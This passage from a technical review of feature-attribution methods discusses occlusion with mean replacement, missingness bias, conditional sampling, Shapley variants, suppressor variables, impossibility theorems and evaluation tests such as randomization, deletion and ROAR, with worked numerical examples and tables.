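When either of two features is enough for the output, replacing only one has no effect, as in the min(1, a + b) example. Real images contain many such redundant features. The transformer that Jain and colleagues tested often kept its prediction with large parts of the image missing, so most of the missing patches can't have been individually necessary. In *Anomalous Behaviour in Loss-Gradient Based Interpretability Methods*, Subramanian, Gururani and colleagues (2022) replaced a random 70% of the pixels in images of handwritten digits with the average value, and a network that told 0 from 1 was still right 99.8% of the time.

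A map with low scores everywhere may therefore mean that the model has plenty of evidence rather than none. Similar backups occur inside language models. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) cites earlier work that removed many attention heads without hurting overall performance, and warns that those heads may still have contributed to particular tasks.

Larger patches can cover a feature and its backup together, but they also cover other things, so it is harder to tell what caused the effect. The position of the patches also affects the scores. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if at least half of a wheel is visible and 0 otherwise, and the wheel fills a 16 by 16 pixel square. If one patch covers that square exactly, its score is 1. If the grid moves by 8 pixels in both directions, four patches each cover a quarter of the wheel, and all of them score 0. Overlapping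 patches reduce this problem but require more runs of the model.

Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide. ResNet-50 showed missingness bias at every size, though less for the very large patches, possibly because larger patches create fewer artificial edges. For the same area, separate 16-pixel squares have 3.5 times as much edge as 56-pixel squares.

They also tried superpixels, which are irregular regions of similar colour that tend to follow the outlines of objects. These avoid cutting a wheel into four pieces, but ResNet-50 was still significantly biased. A dog-shaped grey region still reveals the shape of what it replaced. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that replacing pixels with the mean, or any other fixed value, doesn't necessarily remove information, and that the way a method marks missing regions can add information.

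### Alternatives and their costs

The simplest alternative is to replace the feature with values from other cases in the data and average the resulting outputs. A garage feature is then always 0 or 1. This takes more computation. With 50 random replacements for each of 196 patches, the model must run 9,800 times, plus once for the original. The replacement values are also chosen without regard to the other features, so they can still create impossible combinations. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features, where many of the altered inputs fall well outside the training data.

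Conditional sampling draws the replacement only from values that are plausible given the other features. For the two models above, with a and b both equal to 2, the scores of a are:

| Replacement for a | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Its mean | 2 | −2 |
| Random values from the data | 2 | −3 |
| Random values that are plausible given b | 0.1 | −0.01 |

Only conditional sampling gives the two models similar scores, as one might want for models that nearly agree on real data. But it also makes *a* look almost irrelevant to model 1, even though model 1 adds *a* directly to its output. This happens because the visible *b* predicts the hidden *a* very well, so hiding *a* removes little information.

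Conditional sampling is also hard to carry out. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that it requires an additional model of how the features are related. With thousands of features, that model can be harder to build than the one being explained, and its errors affect the scores. For images, Li and Janson describe a shortcut that samples each pixel conditional on a small surrounding patch instead of the whole image.

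Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the missing region with realistic content. This avoids a grey square, but Sridhar and colleagues caution that such methods are complex and can introduce their own artefacts. If the rest of the image shows a dog's body and the model fills the gap with another dog's head, the classifier's output may hardly change. The head then gets a score near zero, even if the classifier relies on it.

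Another approach is to train the model on incomplete inputs. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out at random, which greatly reduced its bias. Training took about 20 hours on four GPUs, and would take far longer for today's large models. Like adversarial training, this approach produces a different model, whose scores may not apply to the original. Li and Janson add that training with missing parts tends to make a network spread the same computation over many components. Each component's score is then more accurate but less useful, because no single component matters much.

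Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a repair that needs less computation. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear correction to its logits, fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input. With two classes, the correction has only six parameters. They tested it on medical images, exam questions and tables, using a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the decision-tree system XGBoost. It often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did, without lowering accuracy. Replacing black patches with the mean colour gave inconsistent results, and XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two datasets.

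MCal can't recover information that the mask has removed. The resulting scores also describe the model together with its correction, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how the uncorrected model behaves. Retraining has the same problem to a greater degree.

### Whether to break correlations

The choice between mean replacement and conditional sampling is part of a wider dispute about how to handle correlated features. Some researchers want to change one feature and leave the others alone, even if the resulting combination is impossible, while others want to preserve the relationships between features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that each approach is right for some purposes.

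They compare two versions of the Shapley value. The interventional version breaks the correlations, while the observational version fills in hidden features using what the visible ones imply. In a linear model, the interventional score is

weight × (value − mean)

which is exactly the mean-replacement score. One of their examples is the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and every mean equal to 0. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.9 and x₁ is independent of both, the scores work out as follows:

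| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean replacement, or interventional Shapley | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Conditional replacement, one feature at a time | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Observational Shapley | 1 | 2.45 | 2.55 |

Observational Shapley values split credit between the correlated features. Replacing one feature at a time with conditional samples gives them almost no credit, because each can largely be inferred from the other. This method ranks x₁ first, although x₁ has the smallest weight. One-at-a-time occlusion can therefore be more misleading with conditional samples than with the mean.

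People break correlations between features so that the scores describe the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero. Its observational score was nonzero because body mass index is correlated with the features that the model uses, and that score is wrong for someone who wants to know what the model computes.

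They also trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default on loans. For each applicant, they replaced up to ten features with their means, starting with those each method ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This supports using the interventional method to explain a lender's decision, but the test strongly favours that method, because its score in a linear model is the change from replacing a feature with its mean.

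One reason to keep correlations between features is that a model's response to impossible inputs may be unrelated to its predictions on real ones, as with model 2. Crediting features the model doesn't use can also be useful. For example, a lender might remove ethnicity from its model but keep postcodes that reveal it. Mean replacement would give ethnicity a score of zero, while an observational score could show its indirect influence.

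In their other example, from biology, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a linear model that tends to use only one gene from each correlated group. Observational scores recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model did not use. However, training a model that spreads weight across correlated genes also helped, without observational scores.

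To explain a particular model, Chen and colleagues recommend breaking the correlations. This is reasonable if the model's behaviour on the altered inputs matters, as in the earlier example of a faulty sensor. If those inputs could never occur, the score is still true of the model, but it may be a poor explanation of the prediction.

### Mean replacement inside language models

In language models, the usual alternative to mean ablation is to set a component's activation to zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains why using the mean often disrupts the model less. Each component adds its output to a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, which later components read. If a component normally adds about 5 to one of these numbers, later layers have adapted to that 5, and replacing it with zero can disrupt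 them even if the component does nothing specific to the task. The paper found that zero ablation was too disruptive, so the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well.

But the mean may also preserve something that matters. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output into its average and a variation that depends on the input. Zero replacement removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the variation. If a head always adds 5, mean replacement changes nothing and gives the head a score of zero, even if later layers depend heavily on that 5. In preliminary experiments on reasoning models, mean replacement often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads, so the study used zero replacement instead.

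Li and Janson argue that neither value is right. They define a component's importance by the best performance the model could achieve without any information from that component. Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant that reduces performance least on average over a task. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

This can differ from the mean. For example, suppose an activation c is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. The table gives the average squared error in the output after each replacement, for two possible later computations.

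| Later computation | Mean (0) | Random value from the data | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| c² | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the output is always 1, so knowing whether c is 1 or −1 makes no difference. Mean replacement still causes an error, all of it spoofing, because it sets c to 0, a value that never occurs and whose square is 0. In the first row, random replacement does worse than the mean because it often inserts a definite but wrong value.

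A replacement that doesn't depend on the input can't do less damage on average than the best constant, because even a random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from using the mean, zero or random values instead of that constant to spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median component, replacement with the best constant did 33% as much damage as replacement with the mean, 18% as much as random values and 11% as much as zero. By this measure, spoofing caused about two thirds of the damage from mean replacement in a typical component.

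They also compared the component rankings with those from a more careful replacement, which uses activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the best constant, 0.83 for the mean and 0.59 for zero. The mean therefore showed fairly well which components mattered most, but greatly overstated how much they mattered.

Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. It requires training a constant for each component, and the constant depends on the task and the performance measure. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may also activate a mechanism the model did not previously rely on, if the model can reach the same answer in several ways. And because it minimises the average drop in performance over many inputs, it measures a component's importance for a task, while mean-replacement occlusion measures a feature's contribution to one output.

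Li and Janson also question whether activations need to stay on-distribution. A neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other activations in its layer, so nearly any change to that neuron alone creates a combination that never otherwise occurs. They consider this harmless if later layers respond to the replacement as they would to the original value.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) suggests that a better replacement value doesn't solve every problem. Li and Subramani studied five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and science questions. For each task, they identified the most important attention heads and feed-forward blocks and set their activations to zero. With one of their two selection methods, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average,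 than removing those selected for other tasks. Their conclusions held when they used means instead of zeros. A large drop in accuracy can therefore show that a component is needed without showing that it does anything specific to the task.

Some errors come from code that replaces the wrong part of the model's output, whatever the replacement value. In GPT-2, an attention layer combines the outputs of its heads and then mixes them. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* describes an existing program that was meant to remove one head but zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after this mixing. The slice contained contributions from every head, so the program removed part of each head's output and left most of the target head's. Replacing the slice with its mean would have had the same problem.

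## What a score says about the model and about the data

A model can rely heavily on a feature that has no relation to the target. Suppose one sensor records a signal mixed with noise, and a second sensor records only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The target is the signal, which is independent of the noise. Nobody could predict the target from x₂ alone, but x₁ − x₂ recovers it exactly, so that is the ideal model. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use this example to examine methods of explainable AI (XAI). With means of 0, the scores are:

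| Signal | Noise | Input (x₁, x₂) | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input, and mean replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (3, 2) | 1 | 1, −1 | 3, −2 |
| −1 | 2 | (1, 2) | −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −2 |
| 1 | −2 | (−1, −2) | 1 | 1, −1 | −1, 2 |

The model is linear, so these scores have none of the faults described in earlier sections, but they can still mislead readers about the signal. In the last row, the output is 1, the second sensor scores 2 and the first scores −1. A reader would probably conclude that the second sensor had detected the signal, but only the first sensor can detect it.

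### Weights and activation patterns

In practice, a second sensor rarely records exactly the same noise as the first. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues therefore analyse a more general case. The target z is −1 or 1 with equal probability, x₁ is z plus noise, and x₂ is noise only. The two noises are normally distributed with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best classifier is linear, with weights

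w₁ = α

w₂ = −α × c × s₁ / s₂

where α only sets the overall scale. The factor c × s₁ / s₂ is the slope of the best prediction of the first noise from the second. So the classifier estimates the noise in x₁ from x₂ and subtracts it.

In one of their settings, s₁² is 0.8, s₂² is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The weights are then 0.70 and −0.71, so the gradient ranks the suppressor slightly above the only feature that carries information about the target. The suppressor is useful, since the best classifier is right about 87% of the time with x₁ alone and 97% with both features. But the size of its weight also depends on the second sensor's units.

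Gradient times input and mean replacement avoid this problem. Their typical (root-mean-square) score for the suppressor is 53% of that for x₁, and in this two-feature model it is always smaller. The suppressor's typical score is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated.

In 2014, Haufe and other researchers proposed replacing the weights of a linear model with its activation pattern, which is the covariance of each feature with the model's output:

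pattern_j = Cov(x_j, f(x))

For the suppressor, this is

w₁ × c × s₁ × s₂ + w₂ × s₂² = α × c × s₁ × s₂ − α × c × s₁ × s₂ = 0

The classifier removes everything in x₁ that x₂ could predict, so its output is uncorrelated with x₂. The output's covariance with x₁ is α × (1 + s₁² × (1 − c²)), or 0.91 in this setting.

Unlike the scores from the three methods, an activation pattern depends on the model only through the model's outputs on the data. If a equals b throughout the data, the networks (a + b)/2 and 10a − 9b have the same pattern despite their very different weights. The pattern can also give a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. In the house-price model, the number of bathrooms has a weight of zero, but houses with more bathrooms tend to be larger, so the number of bathrooms has a positive covariance with the estimated price.

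| Feature | Does the model use it? | Is it related to the target? | The three methods | Activation pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor with signal and noise | Yes | Yes | Usually nonzero | Nonzero |
| Sensor with noise only | Yes | No | Usually nonzero | Zero |
| Number of bathrooms | No | Yes | Zero | Nonzero |

Observational Shapley values respect the correlations in the data, but Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show that they still give the suppressor a nonzero score. Martin and Haufe (2026) explain why in *cc-Shapley*, using the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their simplified model, the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus random noise. Diabetes affects 15% of patients and is unrelated to breakfast.

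Suppose the reading is 130. Their formula then gives a probability of diabetes of about 97% if the patient ate 30 grams of carbohydrate, 21% for 60 grams and under 0.1% for 100 grams. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes is less likely to be the cause. Carbohydrate therefore gets a negative Shapley value when the patient ate a lot, and a careless reader might conclude that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

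Martin and Haufe's remedy is to calculate how informative each feature would be if someone had set the other features by hand. A glucose level set by hand contains no information about diabetes and no effect of breakfast to correct for, so breakfast's score is zero. This method requires knowing which variables cause which, and the data alone are generally not enough to determine that.

### A benchmark with known suppressors

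In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested attribution methods on artificial 8-by-8-pixel images. The class affected patches at the upper left and lower left. A strong distractor, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right. The upper right was therefore useful only for cancelling the distractor in the upper left. Every pixel also had correlated random noise.

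The benchmark uses 100 generated datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths to train linear classifiers. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right. By the benchmark's standard, a good map ranks the pixels related to the class above all others. The main measure is the probability that a randomly chosen related pixel outranks a randomly chosen unrelated one, ignoring the signs of their scores. Random maps score 0.5 and perfect maps score 1.

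Activation patterns came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at around 0.6. The gradient gave substantial scores to the upper right. The gradient ranked third on the measure for single-image maps from the network-based methods, behind two methods based on activation patterns.

The benchmark did not include gradient times input or mean replacement by name, but it included layer-wise relevance propagation, whose basic version reduces to gradient times input on a one-layer network like this one. Mean replacement would have given nearly the same scores as gradient times input, because the pixels averaged about zero. Relevance propagation did moderately well overall. But on the dataset whose maps the paper shows, it gave much lower scores to the lower left, which contained signal without the distractor, than to the upper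 right, which contained the distractor without signal.

The results depend on what counts as correct. A map that showed every pixel the classifier used would score lower for including the upper right. The pattern-based maps of single images looked much like the average map for the dataset and barely resembled the images themselves, so they do little to explain why the classifier gave a particular answer.

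Later work extends the approach to nonlinear models. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) adds three image tasks that a linear classifier can't solve well, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses these tasks and artificial brain lesions to test a local version of activation patterns. It is less clear how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. Wilming, Budding and colleagues say the effect is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, so they recommend simulations with realistic data from each field.

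### Should a method ignore suppressors?

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue that many popular methods can't serve their intended purposes. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which holds if every feature a method marks as important is statistically associated with the target. All three methods in this report lack this property, as the two-sensor example shows.

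They give several reasons for the requirement. A doctor who sees a high score for a feature known to be unrelated to a disease may reject a good model. A scientist looking for new causes of the disease may waste time on a suppressor. Someone who changes the suppressor will change the model's output but not the patient's health.

Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature like x₂. If the noise rises by 1, both sensors rise by 1 and x₁ − x₂ stays the same, so the output does not depend on the noise, even though the second sensor records only noise.

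The score is still correct about the model, which does multiply x₂ by −1. If the second sensor failed and returned 0 when the signal was 1 and the noise was 2, the output would jump from 1 to 3. The mean-replacement score of −2 matches this difference. In Chen and colleagues' terms, such a score is true to the model but isn't meant to be true to the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that explanations of the model alone and of the model together with the data's dependencies are both valid, for different users. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that a feature's influence on the output may be useful for debugging, but argue that nobody should interpret it without considering the training data.

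This reply works for questions about the model's output, such as what a broken sensor would do or which inputs a developer could remove without changing the predictions. It doesn't help with scientific discovery, which needs facts about the target. Equally accurate models can also have different scores, even when each set of scores is true to its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are strongly correlated. Haufe and colleagues are right to require an association with the target for discovery, although they acknowledge that this isn't sufficient. Choosing what to change in the world also requires knowing the causes.

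Diagnosing faults in a model requires information about both the model and the data. Wilming, Budding and colleagues describe a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. Suppose the normal level is 10 units higher in men. A good model then subtracts 10 from men's readings, and all three methods can give sex a large score. Someone checking for discrimination might delete sex from the model, but that would introduce discrimination, because healthy men would look sicker than healthy women.

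A method with the statistical association property would give sex a score of zero and avoid this mistake. But it would also hide the model's reliance on the 10-unit correction, which could fail at a hospital that measures the marker differently. Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that both influence the model and are related to the target. For diagnosis, it would be better to report the two conditions separately, because a feature that meets only one may be the one worth investigating.

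The association property has another problem when features matter only in combination. In XOR with all four inputs equally common, each feature alone is unrelated to the answer, but the two together determine it. A method with the property would have to treat both as unimportant. Martin and Haufe accept that this makes it insufficient to consider one feature at a time. Their example is the product of two independent features, which is unrelated to either feature alone if each is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The example fails if the features are 0 or 1, because a 1 in either feature then makes a product of 1 more likely.

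### Whether a score shows which way the output will move

A score can be true to the model without answering every question about it. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the model's decision. A positive score for income doesn't establish that it would, and a score of zero doesn't establish that income makes no difference. In a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, however, researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that the rules had no effect on a measure of survival.

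Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that such inferences can be no better than guessing for any method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. If the reference is a set of inputs instead of a single one, completeness uses the average output over the set. Their definition of linear is weaker than the usual one, requiring only that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

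The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The range of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart near the input, and continue in straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.
- At least some of the reference values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.

The proof uses models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. A simple version has one feature, with an input of 2 and a reference of 0. The user wants to know how the output changes as the feature varies between 1 and 3. Below, abs means the absolute value.

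| Model | Output as x rises from 1 to 3 | Output at 2 | Output at 0 | Complete score | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| abs(x − 1) − 1 | Rises | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 − abs(x − 1) | Falls | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 0 | Stays the same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x − 2 | Rises | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With a single feature, completeness means the score must equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0. The first three models all score 0, although one rises, one falls and one is flat. The first and last models are identical between 1 and 3 but have different scores.

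The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour near the input and any score s, we can change the function outside that range so that its average output at the reference equals its output at the input minus s. Completeness then means the score must be s, and linearity means that adding functions of other features doesn't change it.

### What "no better than guessing" means

Suppose someone has to decide from the score alone whether a model rises or falls, and they answer "rises" with probability q when the score is 0. They are right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1 for any q, the same total as for tossing a coin.

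By the theorem, this holds for every rule based on such scores. A rule's worst-case success rate on rising models and its worst-case success rate on falling models add up to at most 1. This limits what a rule can guarantee, but a particular score may still point in the right direction. For example, someone who knows that the model is linear can read the direction from the score and the feature's distance from the reference.

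*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises the theorem as unsurprising, arguing that it only shows that a linear summary can't capture a very complex model, and that correlated features already defeat attribution for much simpler functions. But the theorem doesn't depend on great complexity, since the models in the table have at most two straight pieces. The difficulty arises because the model may behave differently near the reference than near the input.

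Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the problem occurs outside the worst case. They consider the models a × xⁿ − x at x = 1, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For suitable reference values, any complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope in more than a quarter of these models.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect or whether it was large. Integrated gradients and Shapley values did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, perhaps because those networks were simpler. On the image datasets, no method was clearly better than guessing.

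### Which of the three methods the theorem covers

Strictly, the theorem covers none of the three methods, because none is complete for every model in a rich class.

There is also a more basic reason why the theorem doesn't apply to the gradient. The proof changes the model far from the input, which can't affect the gradient (1, −1 and 0 for the first three models in the table). Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough range around the input, the gradient reliably distinguishes models whose output changes noticeably from those whose output hardly changes.

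Gradient times input also separates the same models, giving 2, −2 and 0. Dividing the score by the feature's value recovers the gradient, unless the value is zero. Gradient times input is complete for ReLU networks without added constants, but these networks are too restricted for the theorem to apply, since none of them can compute abs(x − 1) − 1.

Mean replacement is complete for sums of one-feature functions, which include all the models in the proof. When the feature's mean is 0, its score is 0 for each of the first three models. The argument therefore applies to mean replacement as long as the feature's mean lies outside the range of interest, even though the theorem's wording excludes the method. The score correctly compares the output at 2 with the output at the mean, but it can't show what would happen at 2.1.

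### What a gradient guarantees

The gradient's advantage disappears if the user asks about a change that isn't tiny. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could behave on other inputs, beyond what the prediction already reveals. The paper proves that a gradient is uninformative if the model is known only to be differentiable, even if its slope also has a known limit. For any finite set of other inputs, one can alter the function very close to the explained input to give it any allowed gradient there without changing its outputs on that set. The small sine wave in the earlier example had a similar effect.

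The gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change. Suppose the slope for one feature is g, and raising that feature by one unit can change the slope by at most β. Raising the feature by d then changes the output by at least

g × d − ½ × β × d²

which is positive for any d below 2g/β. With a slope of 2 and a β of 10, any increase smaller than 0.4 is certain to raise the output. Without β, the slope of 2 guarantees nothing about an increase of any particular size. A ReLU network has no such limit, because its slope jumps at every crease. Günther and colleagues suggest supplementing explanations with information about how stable the model or the explanation is.

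### Testing the question directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For the first model in the table, outputs of −0.1 at 1.9 and 0.1 at 2.1 suggest that it rises near 2, which the complete score of 0 could not show. A few runs with different incomes and everything else unchanged are enough to answer the loan applicant's question.

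Direct testing can also give guarantees if the model's slope has a known limit. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1, and a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can ever change the output by 0.01. Testing increases of 0.015, 0.03 and 0.045 is enough to detect any such change. Every point in the range is less than 0.01 from a tested point or the starting point, so the output can't move by 0.01 and return to its original value between tests.

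The number of tests needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for a watermark of 10 pixels and a similar limit on the slope, about 20,000 random tests would detect a comparable effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A useful limit on the slope is also hard to find for a large network. Without one, the tests show only how the model behaves on the inputs tested.

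## Experiments that test whether the scores find what a model uses

Running a model on a few chosen inputs can check one score, but judging a whole method takes many scores and an independent way to tell which are right. For the small arithmetic and logic networks described earlier, the right scores followed from the task, but nobody has a list of the pixels that a large image classifier uses. Researchers have therefore looked for indirect checks, such as whether a heatmap changes when the model does, or built models for which they know the right scores in advance.

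### Randomized networks

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They did this for Inception v3 and for smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

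The second test used a new network, trained on shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a normally trained network.

Gradient saliency passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that also discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the input, failed the first test because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random.

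The result for gradient times input depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With signs, the rank correlation between maps of the same photograph before and after randomization fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, the maps stayed similar because both gradients were multiplied by the same photograph. Adebayo and colleagues did not test occlusion, but in a linear model with random weights, the image would also be visible in the occlusion maps.

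Passing these tests is weak evidence that a map is right. A method that returned fresh random noise would pass both, since its maps would always change. In 2023, Binder and other researchers showed that uninformative maps can score well on the first test. They also argued that a correct map should not change completely when only the top layers are random, because the lower layers still respond most strongly to the same parts of the image, and strong responses are likely to keep influencing the output. The test can therefore penalize a method whose maps are correct for a partly random network.

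*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for using random networks as a control in every kind of interpretability research. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they tested many regions without correcting for chance findings.

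The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted their sentiment better than chance. The random model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depended on the words.

The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomized versions of the network and see how far the real result exceeds theirs. Suppose a dog fills 20% of a photograph and 40% of a heatmap's total score falls on it. If an average of 38% falls on the dog in heatmaps from 100 randomized networks, training accounts for almost none of the 40%, so that figure is not good evidence that the network has learned to use the dog.

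Randomizing one block of layers, or using a partly trained network, would answer narrower questions about where and when the network learned something. The paper calls beating a random network a low bar, and its own worked test covers classifiers trained on activations but does not cover heatmaps. It also raises a more fundamental problem, which is that several incompatible explanations may fit the same network equally well.

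### Deletion tests and the replacement value

Deletion tests check how a map ranks features, not just whether the map changes. They remove features in order of score, highest first, and record the output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly, so a lower total of the recorded outputs is better. Like occlusion, the test needs a replacement value for each removed feature.

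Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, applied this test to more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the choice of replacement, such as zero, the mean, noise or a blurred version of the image. They also showed that the problem exists even for linear models.

In a linear model, replacing x_i with r_i lowers the output by

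w_i × (x_i − r_i)

whatever else the test has already replaced. The output therefore falls fastest if the test removes features in order of these drops. But each drop is exactly the occlusion score with r_i as the reference value. If r_i is zero, it is also the gradient times input score. Whoever chooses the replacement for the test has chosen the winner.

For example, take f = 3a + 2b + c at (1, 2, 5), where the output is 12, and suppose the feature means are (1, 0, 4). The gradient is (3, 2, 1), gradient times input gives (3, 4, 5), and mean replacement gives (0, 4, 1), so each method gives a different order for removing the features. The table shows the sum of the outputs after one, two and three removals. The method with the lowest sum in each row does best.

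| What the test does to a removed feature | Gradient (a, b, c) | Gradient times input (c, b, a) | Mean replacement (b, c, a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets it to zero | 14 | **10** | 11 |
| Sets it to its mean | 27 | 25 | **22** |
| Lowers it by 1 | **22** | 26 | 25 |
| Adds noise between 0 and 1 (on average) | 43 | **41** | 41.5 |

Picard and colleagues generalize the first row by proving that gradient times input and zero-reference occlusion are optimal for any linear model when the test replaces features with zeros. Their claim that the gradient is optimal when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 is backwards. This noise averages 0.5 and raises every feature, so the output stays lowest if the test starts with the smallest weights. The gradient order starts with the largest weights and does worst, as in the last row. The gradient order would be best if the test subtracted the noise,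 and all orders would tie on average if the noise averaged zero.

The correction doesn't affect their main conclusion. With zeros, the best order depends on each weight times its feature's value, while with noise it depends only on the weights. Neither result shows that one method explains the linear model better than another, since anyone can read the whole model from its formula.

For nonlinear models, using a deletion test to evaluate occlusion is only partly circular. Occlusion scores features one at a time, but the test removes them cumulatively, so interactions between features can still make occlusion do worse than other methods. A good result is therefore some evidence that occlusion finds what the model uses, but weaker evidence than it seems.

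Interactions can also make a correct map fail a deletion test. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that if either of two features is enough to produce the output, the test counts whichever one is removed first as useless.

Insertion tests instead start from a blank input and restore the highest-scoring features first. Picard and colleagues found that their ResNet-50 rankings depended much less on the replacement value when they used insertion. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, judging by the network's activations. A stable ranking may therefore mostly reflect how the network responds to nearly blank images.

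None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried removed information well while keeping the images ordinary. As described earlier, inpainting may restore what the classifier relies on, such as the snow behind a husky. They propose an image optimized so that the network's last layer receives only zeros. This gave a better compromise, but every network needs its own image.

### Removing pixels and retraining

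The lower output in a deletion test can come from lost information or from the strangeness of the altered image. To separate the two, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, retrain the network on the altered images. They call their test ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested.
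2. Replace a fixed share of them, highest scores first, with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower is better for the method.

A first experiment showed why retraining matters. After a random 90% of the pixels were removed from ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 trained on intact images was right 0.5% of the time. One trained on the altered images was right 63.53% of the time, compared with 76.68% for a network trained and tested on intact images. So most of the information needed to classify the photographs was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

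They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which placed those four last. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they removed features in that order, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

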